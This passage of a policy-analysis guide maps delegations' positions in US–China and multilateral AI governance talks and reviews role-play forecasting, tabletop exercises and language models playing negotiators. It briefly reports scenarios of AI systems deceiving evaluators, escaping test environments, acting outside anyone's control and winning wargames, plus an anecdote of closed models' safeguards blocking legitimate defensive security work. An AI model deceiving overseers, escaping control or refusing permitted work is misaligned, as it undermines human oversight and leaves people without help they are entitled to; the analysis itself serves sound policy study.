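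In the published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, neither government announced rules for the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have made progress in private, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The United States refused Xi most clearly on chips. Looser American controls were among his main requests in September, but after Shenzhen, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested the newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them.

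Neither government accepted a limit on the pace of development or a right for outsiders to monitor training inside a laboratory. The day before the Washington summit, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with something all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The United States and China began with a two-country version of the last step. Such a channel commits each government to little, since each can still decide what to report, so agreeing to it is weak evidence that they would accept the earlier steps.

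### Positions on six issues

The table gives each delegation's position and, in brackets, how sure an analyst can be of it. Confidence is high where laws, votes or repeated official statements agree, medium where the evidence is indirect or comes from a few statements, and low where the position is mostly inferred. "Unclear" means an analyst should leave the entry blank and test how much it matters.

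| Issue | United States | China | European Union | UK and Singapore | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Bilateral talks, like-minded countries and standards bodies, without UN authority (high) | The UN, alongside an organisation of its own (high) | EU law and standards bodies, with the UN for scientific advice (high) | Safety institutes and SC 42 (medium) | The UN (high) |
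| Binding force | Voluntary standards (high) | Binding rules for public services, guidance on frontier risks (high) | Binding law supported by standards (high) | Mostly voluntary (medium) | Divided (medium) |
| Who tests | Developers, with a federal centre by agreement (medium) | Developers, with state inspection (medium) | Developers, with checks by the European Commission (high) | A national institute in the UK, shared test methods in Singapore (medium) | National laboratories as well as foreign ones (low) |
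| Incident reports | Alerts between governments (medium) | Alerts between governments (medium) | Mandatory reports by developers (high) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access to technology | Controls on the best chips (high) | Looser controls (high) | Help with building capacity (medium) | Unclear for the UK, reliable supply for Singapore (low) | More access and training (high) |
| Pace of development | No international limits (high) | No stated view on any specific mechanism (medium) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but against safety rules that deny them technology (medium) |

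Almost every delegation's statements call for human control of AI. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, Bessent wants human judgment in command, and Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that retaining human judgment and control was the top priority. An analyst who coded "supports human control" as an issue would find near-unanimous agreement. The delegations can all accept the phrase because it leaves open which humans are in control, of what, and how anyone would check.

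### The United States

The United States most likely wants to keep its lead in AI and to prevent anyone else from gaining authority over it. Bessent said in an interview that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If he means this, he sees the lead itself as a safety measure, and the United States would need large concessions on other issues to accept a limit on the pace of development.

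Washington's opposition to UN authority is the easiest entry to support, since its votes and speeches are consistent. Its view of regulation itself is less certain. In September Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, which suggests that he preferred enforcing existing law to writing new rules. By 19 November he was saying he favoured sensible regulation. He may have changed his mind, or wanted to sound agreeable after a friendly summit. But he rejected "globalist" regulation the same day, so he may object mainly to rules that an international body would control. An analyst should therefore score international authority and domestic rules as separate issues.

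American officials work with companies on voluntary standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. ANSI's project on frontier risks, announced a year later, also depends on companies choosing to take part. A package of developer tests and voluntary standards is therefore a natural opening offer for the United States. These policies are weaker evidence of the minimum terms it would accept, because a government can start with voluntary rules to move quickly and still sign a firmer agreement.

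The US delegation also represents people who want very different things. Bessent leads the dialogue with China but publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict chip exports. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for shared international rules a day before Trump said he wanted to leave everything as it was. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not joined their calls, according to Roytburg. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development altogether.

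Congress has more influence over chips than over pace. An analyst at the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, expects Democrats to press for stricter export controls after the new Congress meets in January. Trump's personal offer to sell Blackwell chips later may be worth less to China than it sounds because, in Putnam's terms, he can promise it abroad without being sure of support at home.

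### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It lists dangers many people associate with American debates, including AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators, or break out of test environments. TC260 also asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, as technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

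China's binding rules, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, by contrast apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They can require a security assessment before launch, and regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms. After launch, the company has to control content, protect users and label what its system generates. The state therefore has extensive access to a public chatbot but weaker control over a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use. Zhao adds that a company that only publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, may not count as offering a service.

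Open models spread Chinese technology and support the claim that China shares AI with the world, but nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded. Chinese officials may therefore disagree about what a safety standard should do, since some worry about systems escaping control and others want Chinese models used everywhere. Commercial pressure also makes Beijing's interests harder to judge. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, so they have to show growth, while the cost of computing may force some companies to train less.

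Internationally, China prefers to work through the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and it voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed. In July 2026 it also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In both cases, China probably wants rules to be made where developing countries are numerous and the United States cannot choose the members. The new organisation suggests that China doesn't want to depend entirely on the UN. A delegation could easily overestimate how much China would value a UN process that gave it no real part in writing the rules.

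| Issue | China's position | Washington's position | Where they might meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| International authority | A UN-centred system | No UN authority | Technical bodies such as SC 42, where both already take part |
| Frontier risks | National guidance, with inspection of public services | Voluntary standards written with companies | Shared test methods that neither has to make law |
| Serious incidents | Early warning and emergency response systems | A direct channel between governments | An agreed list of incidents to report |
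| Chips | Fewer restrictions | Restrictions on the best chips | Possibly older chips, after a delay |

The last column is an inference from the published positions, and no government has offered these as a package.

China's views on the pace of AI development are easy to misjudge. Trump's statement in September that Beijing also wanted to leave AI alone is poor evidence of them, because it is second-hand and matches the American position. On 14 September a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about calls to slow frontier development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman criticised threat narratives and "vicious competition". According to Zhao, the spokesman was replying to Amodei's framing and did not commit China for or against any particular way of slowing down.

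Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace, a continued ban on chip sales to China, and measures to stop others from copying or stealing American models. Zhao expects Beijing to assess the safety benefits and the competitive effects together. That would violate the additive value model's assumption that preferences on one issue don't depend on the outcome of another. For example, if China could buy the best chips, it might prefer a mutual slowdown to none, because it would have time to catch up. If the controls stayed, it might prefer no slowdown, because a mutual one would preserve the American lead. No set of separate weights for pace and chips can represent both preferences, so the analyst should merge the two issues.

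How much China would concede for access to chips is also uncertain. Bessent noted that Chinese orders for the H200 were low and attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips. He has an interest in playing down the demand. But if orders really are low, China either wants much better chips than the H200 or cares less about foreign supply than its protests suggest. More H200s would be worth little to China in either case, but Blackwells might be worth a lot if it wants better chips.

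### The European Union

The EU has the clearest position on binding force because it has already legislated. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. Under the code, a first report is due within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within fifteen days of learning of serious harm to someone's health.

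The EU has a large market but few leading developers, so its main source of influence is its rules on who may sell there. It probably wants an international standard that keeps other countries' requirements close to its own. European companies would then avoid a second set of tests, and foreign developers would have less reason to complain about the EU's tests. The EU might therefore accept a voluntary standard, provided that the text was precise enough for its lawmakers to refer to. An analyst who looked only at the AI Act might wrongly expect the EU to insist on a treaty.

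EU members are less united than their joint statements suggest. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of strict legal duties for the makers of foundation models. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final law went further than the three governments had wanted, but the interest in protecting domestic developers remains and could affect negotiations in SC 42. The Commission takes part there only as a liaison organisation, so the national standards bodies hold the votes.

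The EU's support for the UN panel and its emphasis on the panel's independence are well documented. There is too little evidence to assign the EU a position on the pace of AI development. Mandatory testing can delay a release, but a government that supports testing does not necessarily want slower development.

### The United Kingdom, Singapore and other countries that invest in testing

The United Kingdom has spent heavily on a national institute that tests frontier models. Developers grant the institute access largely by agreement. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which put the emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. The same month, the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national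 security.

These choices fit a country that expects to gain influence through expertise. British officials cannot order an American company to change a model, but they can find a weakness in it before anyone else does. The UK therefore probably cares a lot about whether national institutes get access to models and whether others accept their results. It has less to gain from a standard that leaves testing to developers alone. The evidence for this interest is mostly the UK's spending, which is stronger evidence than a speech but does not show what the UK would concede to get that access and acceptance.

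Singapore has focused more on test methods. It proposed SC 42's standard for testing generative AI and hosted the committee's April 2026 meeting. A small trading country benefits when a company can test a product once and sell it in many places, and a method from a widely accepted body would serve that interest better than one from Washington or Beijing.

Singapore also has to buy its chips abroad. According to HeadTopics, the American rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using data centres in those countries. Singapore therefore has a practical reason to care about both testing and access to technology, which Washington would rather negotiate separately. It is unclear how strongly Singapore would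 press the issue of access, since open criticism could damage the goodwill it needs to get licences.

Canada belongs to the same group because of its safety institute, but its public position goes further. Prime Minister Mark Carney told the Asia-Pacific meeting in Shenzhen that the absence of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. A forecaster who treated all the testing countries as one bloc would miss this difference.

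### Developing countries

Most developing countries want a share in both the technology and the decisions about it. When the UN created its scientific panel, the Group of 77 and China asked for capacity-building and a real part in writing the rules. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned governments not to use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as criticism of American export controls.

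They therefore stress different risks. Bessent has named uncontrollable agents (AI programs that act on their own) and attacks by non-state groups as subjects for the dialogue with China. Many developing countries worry at least as much about dependence on a few foreign companies. Strict testing could increase that dependence, even if it improves safety, by making it harder for countries without an AI laboratory to start one. Roytburg observes that well-funded companies would find it easiest to meet the requirements that American executives propose.

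Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave the Security Council a practical argument for access. OpenAI's models had hacked his company in the summer. He said that when his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. The incident shows why a delegation might sincerely regard access as part of safety, although one case at a company that favours open models cannot settle whether they are safer in general.

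In the invented negotiation among four delegations, D gave 60 of its 100 points to a testing fund and only 15 to foreign observers. Many members of the Group of 77 may have similar priorities, but their positions differ too much to use D's figures for all of them. Brazil helped propose treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Paraguay voted with the United States against appointing the UN panel. India has its own mirror committee for AI standards and objects to some human rights language on military AI. More than 100 of the group's 130-plus members did not join China's new organisation at its launch.

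Speeches by the group's chair are good evidence that access and capacity matter to most members, but the chair seldom mentions incident deadlines or testing methods, so the speeches are poor evidence of what members want on those issues. A delegation that needs the group's votes would learn more by offering a few countries a specific choice, such as a larger training fund with foreign tests or a smaller fund with tests in a regional laboratory.

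### Attendance and influence

Governments also show their priorities by where they send people. China hosted SC 42's first plenary in Beijing in April 2018, and its market regulator says China has led the development of 78 international AI standards. The United States supplies the committee's secretariat through ANSI. This work takes staff and money for years, so interest shown this way is hard to fake. It doesn't show what a country wants from the standards, because a government can send experts to speed up a text, weaken it or learn what others are planning.

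Influence is harder to measure. Each participating country has one vote on a draft, however many experts it sends. The experts in ISO working groups take part in a personal capacity, and their employers may have separate interests. SC 42's first chair came from the American side, which ran the secretariat, but he worked for the Chinese company Huawei. His post would therefore count as American if sorted by national body but Chinese if sorted by employer. ISO also expects a chair to be neutral, so neither country should have gained much from the post.

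Low attendance is as ambiguous as absence from a UN vote, because a small standards body may care about the result but be unable to afford flights to two plenaries a year.

International indices of AI governance are even less useful for this purpose. A country typically scores well on them if it has a strategy, laws and public institutions. The EU may score well because it has a detailed law, but its score would not show whether it wants incidents reported within two days or fifteen. Two countries with the same score can also want opposite things. An index is more useful for estimating whether a country could carry out what it signs, for example by checking whether it has a regulator that could receive the reports.

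The committee's comment forms are a better source for those who have access to them. Suppose one national body sends thirty experts and proposes 200 changes to a draft on testing, and the committee accepts 20. Another sends three experts and proposes 15 changes, and the committee accepts 12. The first body changed more of the text, though a much smaller share of its proposals succeeded. If 18 of its 20 accepted changes corrected grammar, and one of the second body's changed "should" to "shall" in the clause on outside tests, the smaller team probably had more influence on what developers will have to do.

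## Role-play by national teams

A table of positions shows only where delegations start. A delegation can explore how they might react to an offer, a change of wording or a threat to leave by holding a role-play beforehand, in which people act as the delegations and negotiate. Officials often call this a tabletop exercise because the players sit around a table with a written scenario.

### Building the exercise

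Suppose country A wants to rehearse the invented negotiation over testing, incident reports and a testing fund before it meets B, C and D. Its organisers form a team for each of the four countries. Teams of two or more work better than single players because the members have to argue about what to do, as real delegates would.

Each team gets a confidential brief that sets out its country's interests, the limits of its mandate and what the country expects to happen if the talks fail. The brief can assign points to each option, but players also need the reasons behind the points to judge options that nobody has scored. For example, country C's brief might say that a foreign developer once hid an accident from C's government for three months. The team could then work out that a prompt confidential report is worth more to C than a public one much later.

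All the teams also get a bracketed draft text and the same description of the situation. In *Role Playing*, a review of the method for forecasters, Armstrong (2001) recommends keeping the description to about a page, because players will not remember more. He also recommends that players read their roles before the description. In one experiment he cites, 47 pairs of players read their roles before the description of a legal case and 47 pairs read them afterwards, and the two groups reached different outcomes. Reading roles first also matches real negotiations, where delegates know whose side they are on before they see the facts.

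In each of two or three rounds, the teams plan in private, make opening statements, bargain in the corridor and then work through the text on a screen. A referee keeps time, applies the forum's decision rule and plays everyone outside the room, especially the ministries at home. Before the last round, for example, the referee might tell B's team that its industry ministry no longer allows it to accept mandatory reports. Players may improvise as long as they stay in role.

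At the end, each player independently writes down what the teams decided, in case the two sides of a deal have understood it differently. If time has run out, the players write down what they think would have happened.

In the debriefing, the organisers compare the results with predictions that A's experts wrote down before the exercise. After five sessions, A's record might look like this:

| A's prediction | Result | What to find out |
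|---|---|---|
| C will accept developer tests if reports are mandatory | C accepted in one session out of five | Does C trust developers' own tests at all? |
| B will refuse mandatory reports | B accepted in four sessions, in return for a fund | Could B's delegates defend this at home? |
| D will support C on testing | D ignored testing in four sessions and bargained over the fund | How large a fund does D need? |

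The people playing C did not behave as A's experts had expected. This cannot prove that A was wrong about the real C, because A's own staff wrote C's brief. Either the prediction or the brief needs more work, so A should ask its embassies and, where possible, the other delegations the questions in the last column.

### Training, surprises and forecasts

Delegations use role-play to train their members, to find surprises and to forecast what others will decide. An exercise designed for one of these purposes may be badly suited to another.

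A single session can be enough for training if the real delegates take part. The referee may stop the game to explain a rule of procedure, or give a struggling team a hint.

Organisers who want surprises should leave the possible outcomes open and vary the players. A single session can justify the whole exercise if a team does something unexpected, such as proposing the institute without foreign observers. A computer that scores only the listed packages would never find that option.

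Forecasting is more demanding because the organisers need a fixed list of outcomes, a referee who does not steer the players, and several groups that have not watched one another play. Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and more if the results differ widely. The forecast probability of an outcome is the share of sessions that end in it. For example, if a union goes on strike in four sessions out of five, the forecast is an 80 per cent chance of a strike.

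It is best to decide whether a role-play is meant for training or forecasting before writing the briefs, because the two purposes can conflict. A hint from the referee improves training but makes the forecast less reliable. Delegates who have played the scenario three times are better prepared, but they are no longer independent of one another.

### Tests against real decisions

Most of the evidence on role-play as a forecasting method comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They took real conflicts, disguised the names and listed possible decisions for each. Groups of players, mostly students, acted out a conflict and chose a decision from its list. Green and Armstrong then compared the groups' choices with what had happened.

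Across Armstrong's first five cases, role-play was right 56 per cent of the time, while people who only read about the conflict and gave an opinion were right 16 per cent. Armstrong calls the second group experts, but Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, acknowledges that people like them had no special knowledge of the cases. Green's study covered six conflicts and added forecasts by 21 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. Role-play was right in 64 per cent of sessions and the game theorists in 37 per cent of their forecasts.

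Critics replied that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had already tried to forecast, and dropped one of the original six because only one side had taken part in it, leaving eight. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, asked experts, including specialists in industrial relations and conflict management, to forecast the same eight. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

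| Conflict | Chance | Experts | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree over new steel plants | 33 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
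| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

The experts did little better than someone picking from the list at random, and those with more than five years' experience did slightly worse than the others. Role-play had the best score in all eight cases. If it were no better than the game theorists, the chance of it beating them in all eight would be 1 in 256. In every case except the artists' protest, the most common result among the role-play groups matched the real decision.

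The advantage seems to come from acting out the conflict with other people. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss the case from the decision-makers' point of view. Their forecasts were hardly different from those of people who had not seen the roles. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, found the same with nine conflicts. Forecasters who imagined themselves in each party's place were right 31 to 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for chance and 60 per cent for groups that acted out the conflicts. According to a later version of *Role Thinking*, some of these forecasters were naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts. This suggests that a delegation would gain little from asking its China specialist to "think like Beijing".

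Armstrong and another professor negotiated a new contract with the publisher of their journal. Armstrong was confident they would reach agreement, but the talks failed. When he later had groups role-play the same negotiation, 42 per cent of them also failed to agree.

These results have weaknesses that matter for AI talks. Nearly all of the results come from the method's advocates. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, says that the flaws in Green's first study favoured the game theorists, but he was not a neutral judge. He concedes that researchers may pick cases because the outcome was surprising, which would make experts look bad. Green checked for a similar bias against game theorists by splitting his eight cases into those they had found easy and those they had found hard. Role-play reduced errors by almost half compared with the game theorists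 in both groups, so this bias probably does not explain the result.

Hindsight is harder to rule out. Most of the descriptions were written after the outcome was known, and a writer who knows how a dispute ended may include the facts that point to that ending. The football case is reassuring because Armstrong based the description on press reports from before the negotiations and published his forecast of a strike months before it began. A delegation must write its briefs before the outcome is known, so it should expect a success rate below 62 per cent.

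Only the water dispute was between governments. In 1975, Iraq and Syria were massing troops on their border after a new Syrian dam reduced the flow of the Euphrates, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. Students got the outcome right in nine sessions out of ten. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and most of the game theorists got it right too.

Armstrong expects role-play to work best when two parties are in conflict and worst when there are many. Washington and Lee University has long held mock conventions at which students choose a presidential candidate for the party out of office. In the twelve contests from 1936 to 1984 for which polls were available, the students picked the right candidate eight times, as often as the polls did. Role-play is therefore more promising for forecasting the US–China talks on an incident channel than for forecasting a ballot of 39 national bodies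 in SC 42. A delegation would do better to forecast the ballot by counting likely votes, and to keep role-play for the few delegations drafting a disputed clause.

A correct forecast may be of no use if people don't believe it. Green describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. The players' behaviour was so far from what the executives thought competitors would or should do that they ignored the result. The result proved right, and one of the company's managers later said they had found this out "to our cost". If the organiser had made the executives write down their predictions and compare them with the results, they might at least have debated the forecast.

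### Exercises on AI

In many of the best-documented exercises on AI, participants rehearse how one government would respond to a crisis. In 2026 the research organisation RAND ran three of them with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each country played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government had helped fund, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer but none over the new model.

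The exercise gives other delegations useful information about what European officials may want, although it did not rehearse a negotiation because all the players were on the same side. The players could not assess the model's risks independently and had to rely on what its developer told them. They wanted their own technical capacity to test models and agreed-upon thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries. They considered international cooperation necessary but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. This suggests that European delegations might value an incident procedure agreed in advance more than their public statements indicate.

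RAND's Day After AGI series does the same for the United States. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, each with different players. In each run, 10 to 16 people acted as the president's senior national security officials for two hours. They first had to respond to a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Players loosely represented their assigned departments and did not have to imitate real officials.

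Players in the RAND exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI agent. A Chinese delegation could infer that American negotiators would want incident alerts to contain enough technical detail to trace the cause. RAND made the exercise short and easy to repeat so that it could collect ideas from people with different experience. RAND did not intend it to forecast what a real president would do.

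Intelligence Rising, a game described in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a negotiation. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible AI advances. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' moves, and the facilitator then works out the combined results. A team can therefore sign an agreement and secretly break it in the next turn.

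The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The 2024 version adds that cooperation was hard and deception was common, even after teams had agreed to slow down. It also reports that the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most frequent events. Companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments and neglect it internally.

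The findings are what three senior facilitators recalled when an outside specialist questioned them, with no count of how many agreements the teams made or broke, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a sample of 43 negotiations. The facilitators had also helped design the game, mainly as a teaching tool to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Its rules put the teams in a race from the start, so it cannot show how likely a race is. The more useful finding for a delegation is that teams quickly suspected one another of cheating when they had no good way to check. A delegation could run its own version with one change, such as a right to inspect, and see whether agreements last longer.

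Role-play can also test the wording of an agreement. *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), an announcement from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, presents a method for finding out whether a treaty clause still works when players try to get around it. The announcement gives no results, but the idea is easy to try. One team could draft a clause requiring AI developers to report "serious" incidents within ten days, and another could spend an hour thinking of incidents that a developer could plausibly call minor.

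### When the brief decides the result

One player's account of two AI Futures games shows how much the outcome can depend on the briefs. These games are set in the last months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the first game, the organisers cast the US government as much more cautious and competent than they expected it to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the human side won easily. In the second, they made China the cautious and competent government instead, but China also regarded American dominance of AI as unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

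The player's explanation is that China had much less bargaining power than the United States, which had more computing power and more influence abroad. Without a deal, the United States expected to win the race at some risk of losing control of its AI systems. In the first game, China was therefore glad to accept almost any pause that gave it a share of the benefits. In the second, the United States was not worried about losing control, so China had nothing to offer it. China could not even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its proposal. In the value model, the American reservation level was too high for any package China could offer.

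That explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to establish it. The organisers also made the United States less cautious in the second game, so two briefs changed at once. The player representing the AIs drew their goals from a range that included hostile and friendly ones, so luck may have affected the outcome. One participant thought China could have won by pressing for a deal earlier and more boldly.

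The same thing can happen in the invented negotiation, where the only package that all four could accept depended on how much C valued mandatory reports. The teams can agree on that package if A puts its mistaken first estimate into C's brief. With the corrected figure, C's team should refuse however well the others argue, and the talks will probably fail. A would learn little from that failure, because it would follow from the figure A put in the brief.

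A can deal with this by preparing two briefs for C and running half the sessions with each. If the teams reach agreement about equally often under both briefs, A does not need to know which is right. If they reach agreement under one but not the other, the difference between the briefs is what A most needs to check about C. The same method works for reservation levels, which are usually the least certain part of a brief.

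### World Climate

In World Climate, players rehearse a negotiation among many delegations. They represent countries or blocs, the UN Secretary-General, and outside groups such as activists and journalists. The climate organisation Climate Interactive and two American universities developed the game, and MIT Sloan's *Making Progress Under Pressure II* describes how it works. Delegations negotiate in rounds and make pledges on emissions, forests and funding. The organisers enter these into C-ROADS, a computer simulator, which estimates how much the world would warm by 2100. The players have two to three hours to reach pledges that would keep warming below 2°C.

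The C-ROADS simulator gives every delegation the same estimate of what all the pledges would achieve together, so players can stop arguing about whether they have done enough and argue about who should do more. The simulator cannot be used to determine who should do more, what a delegation would accept in return for a larger pledge, or whether real governments would keep their word. Those judgements come from the briefs and the players.

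The European University Institute in Florence expanded the game into a full day in which 40 students shared 35 roles. They negotiated in an imagined 2030, shortly after a heatwave had killed 20 million people in India. Developing countries refused to pledge anything until richer ones promised money for climate damage. At one point, the student journalists reported that the world was heading for 2.7°C of warming. The final agreement would have limited it to 1.9°C.

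The students were taking a course on responsible negotiation and knew that they were supposed to get below 2°C, so their result does not forecast a real climate conference. In the debriefing, participants asked for better representation of Africa and the Middle East and for clearer rules of procedure. The organisers added roles such as South Africa and Saudi Arabia, wrote a guide to what players may do, and gave each country a profile of its debt, politics and energy use. The profiles help because a player who does not know that a country is deep in debt can easily misjudge how much it needs a fund.

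Organisers of an AI role-play have no accepted simulator for calculating what an agreement would achieve. For example, if the teams agree that developers should test their own models and report incidents within fifteen days, nobody can calculate how many accidents this would prevent. A referee has to estimate the effect, so players who disagree with the referee about AI risk may reject the exercise's lesson. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the referee's assumptions beforehand, or by having two referees with different views judge the same agreement.

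### Better players and better briefs

People tend to assume that others will respond as they would, and players bring this assumption to their roles. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players had trouble switching quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. An American team would probably find it even harder to play a Chinese negotiator.

Armstrong found little evidence that casting matters, and students playing Iraq and Syria did well. But those students chose from a short list of dramatic options, while a delegation negotiating AI standards may need to know whether its counterpart would accept "should" in one clause in return for "shall" in another. Casting people who have worked in the country or negotiated with it helps with such details, as does quoting the country's own documents in the brief. Organisers can also have two teams swap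 roles. If the outcome changes, it depends more on the players than on the countries.

It is unclear whether players should do what they themselves would do in the role or what they think the real officials would do. Armstrong recommends running some sessions each way, and having less confidence in the forecast if the results differ.

A single session is weak evidence of how often the delegations would agree, and even ten leave a lot of uncertainty. If six out of ten end in agreement, the long-run rate with the same briefs could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent. More sessions would narrow that range but would not correct a mistake in the briefs, because every group would repeat it. Extra sessions cost less than good briefs. Green estimates that an experienced person takes about a week to describe a conflict, while ten role-plays by students cost about as much as ten hours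 of an expert's time.

The people who could best correct a brief usually work for the other side. Officials from C cannot join A's rehearsal, and A would not want them to see A's brief. Retired diplomats, academics and officials from third countries can partly replace them by reading C's brief, without A's, and marking what seems wrong.

Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track II, are another source. Participants speak for themselves and not for their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends that dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts take place somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland, include participants from third countries, and have a rule that nobody reveals who said what. Organisers can provide translators and a glossary of AI safety terms. These would also help with briefs, since an apparent disagreement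 about "incidents" may be a problem of translation.

Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than other participants, which may limit what they can say. The same imbalance existed at the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War. Analysts should therefore be careful about what they infer from a participant's silence, and should not treat a scientist's personal opinion as a change in Beijing's position.

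A delegation could also do damage by using these meetings to find out how far the other side will go. Guest and colleagues want participants to work on technical questions together instead of negotiating, and they warn that governments may see the meetings as improper contact with an adversary or fear leaks of technical secrets. If Chinese experts suspected that their remarks were going into an American negotiating brief, they would probably say less or stop coming. It is safer to ask about things they can discuss openly, such as how a laboratory learns of an accident and whom it has to tell. The answers would still improve a brief, because a team playing China could then judge whether a two-day deadline is realistic for a Chinese developer.

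## Language models in the role of delegations

A delegation might manage ten role-play sessions with people, but it can run hundreds overnight with language models playing every party. Usually, separate copies of one model play all the delegations. The organisers give each copy a prompt (written instructions) containing the scenario, the rules and either a country brief or a secret score sheet, and no copy can read another's prompt. On each turn, a program sends one copy the latest public messages, and the copy returns a reply and a proposal in a fixed format. After a set number of turns, one party proposes a final package. The program adds up the points each party would get from the package and compares each total with that party's reservation level.

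This procedure can show whether a model bargains well for the preferences in its instructions, but not whether a real state has those preferences. In the invented negotiation, A's analysts misjudged how much C valued mandatory reports. A model given their score sheet could play C flawlessly and still accept a package that the real C would refuse. A high score on a negotiation test is therefore no evidence of what China would accept. Conversely, a model might know every document China has published on AI and still bargain badly.

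### Scoreable games

In 1985, Lawrence Susskind described scoreable games as a way to teach negotiation. Abdelnabi and colleagues based their six-party game for language models on one of them. In their game, the party proposing a construction project opens with its ideal deal and makes a final offer after 24 turns.

GPT-4, the best model the researchers tested, found a deal that satisfied at least five parties in 81 per cent of games and all six in 33 per cent. For the older GPT-3.5, the corresponding rates were 20 and 8 per cent. When the researchers changed the thresholds to cut the number of possible deals that would succeed from 55 to 17, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30 per cent.

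GPT-4's success rate also depended heavily on the prompt. One version told each party to calculate its own score for earlier deals and to list three candidate deals before choosing one. Only 15 per cent of those games succeeded, because the parties tended to pick the deal that scored highest for themselves. Without those two steps, 81 per cent succeeded.

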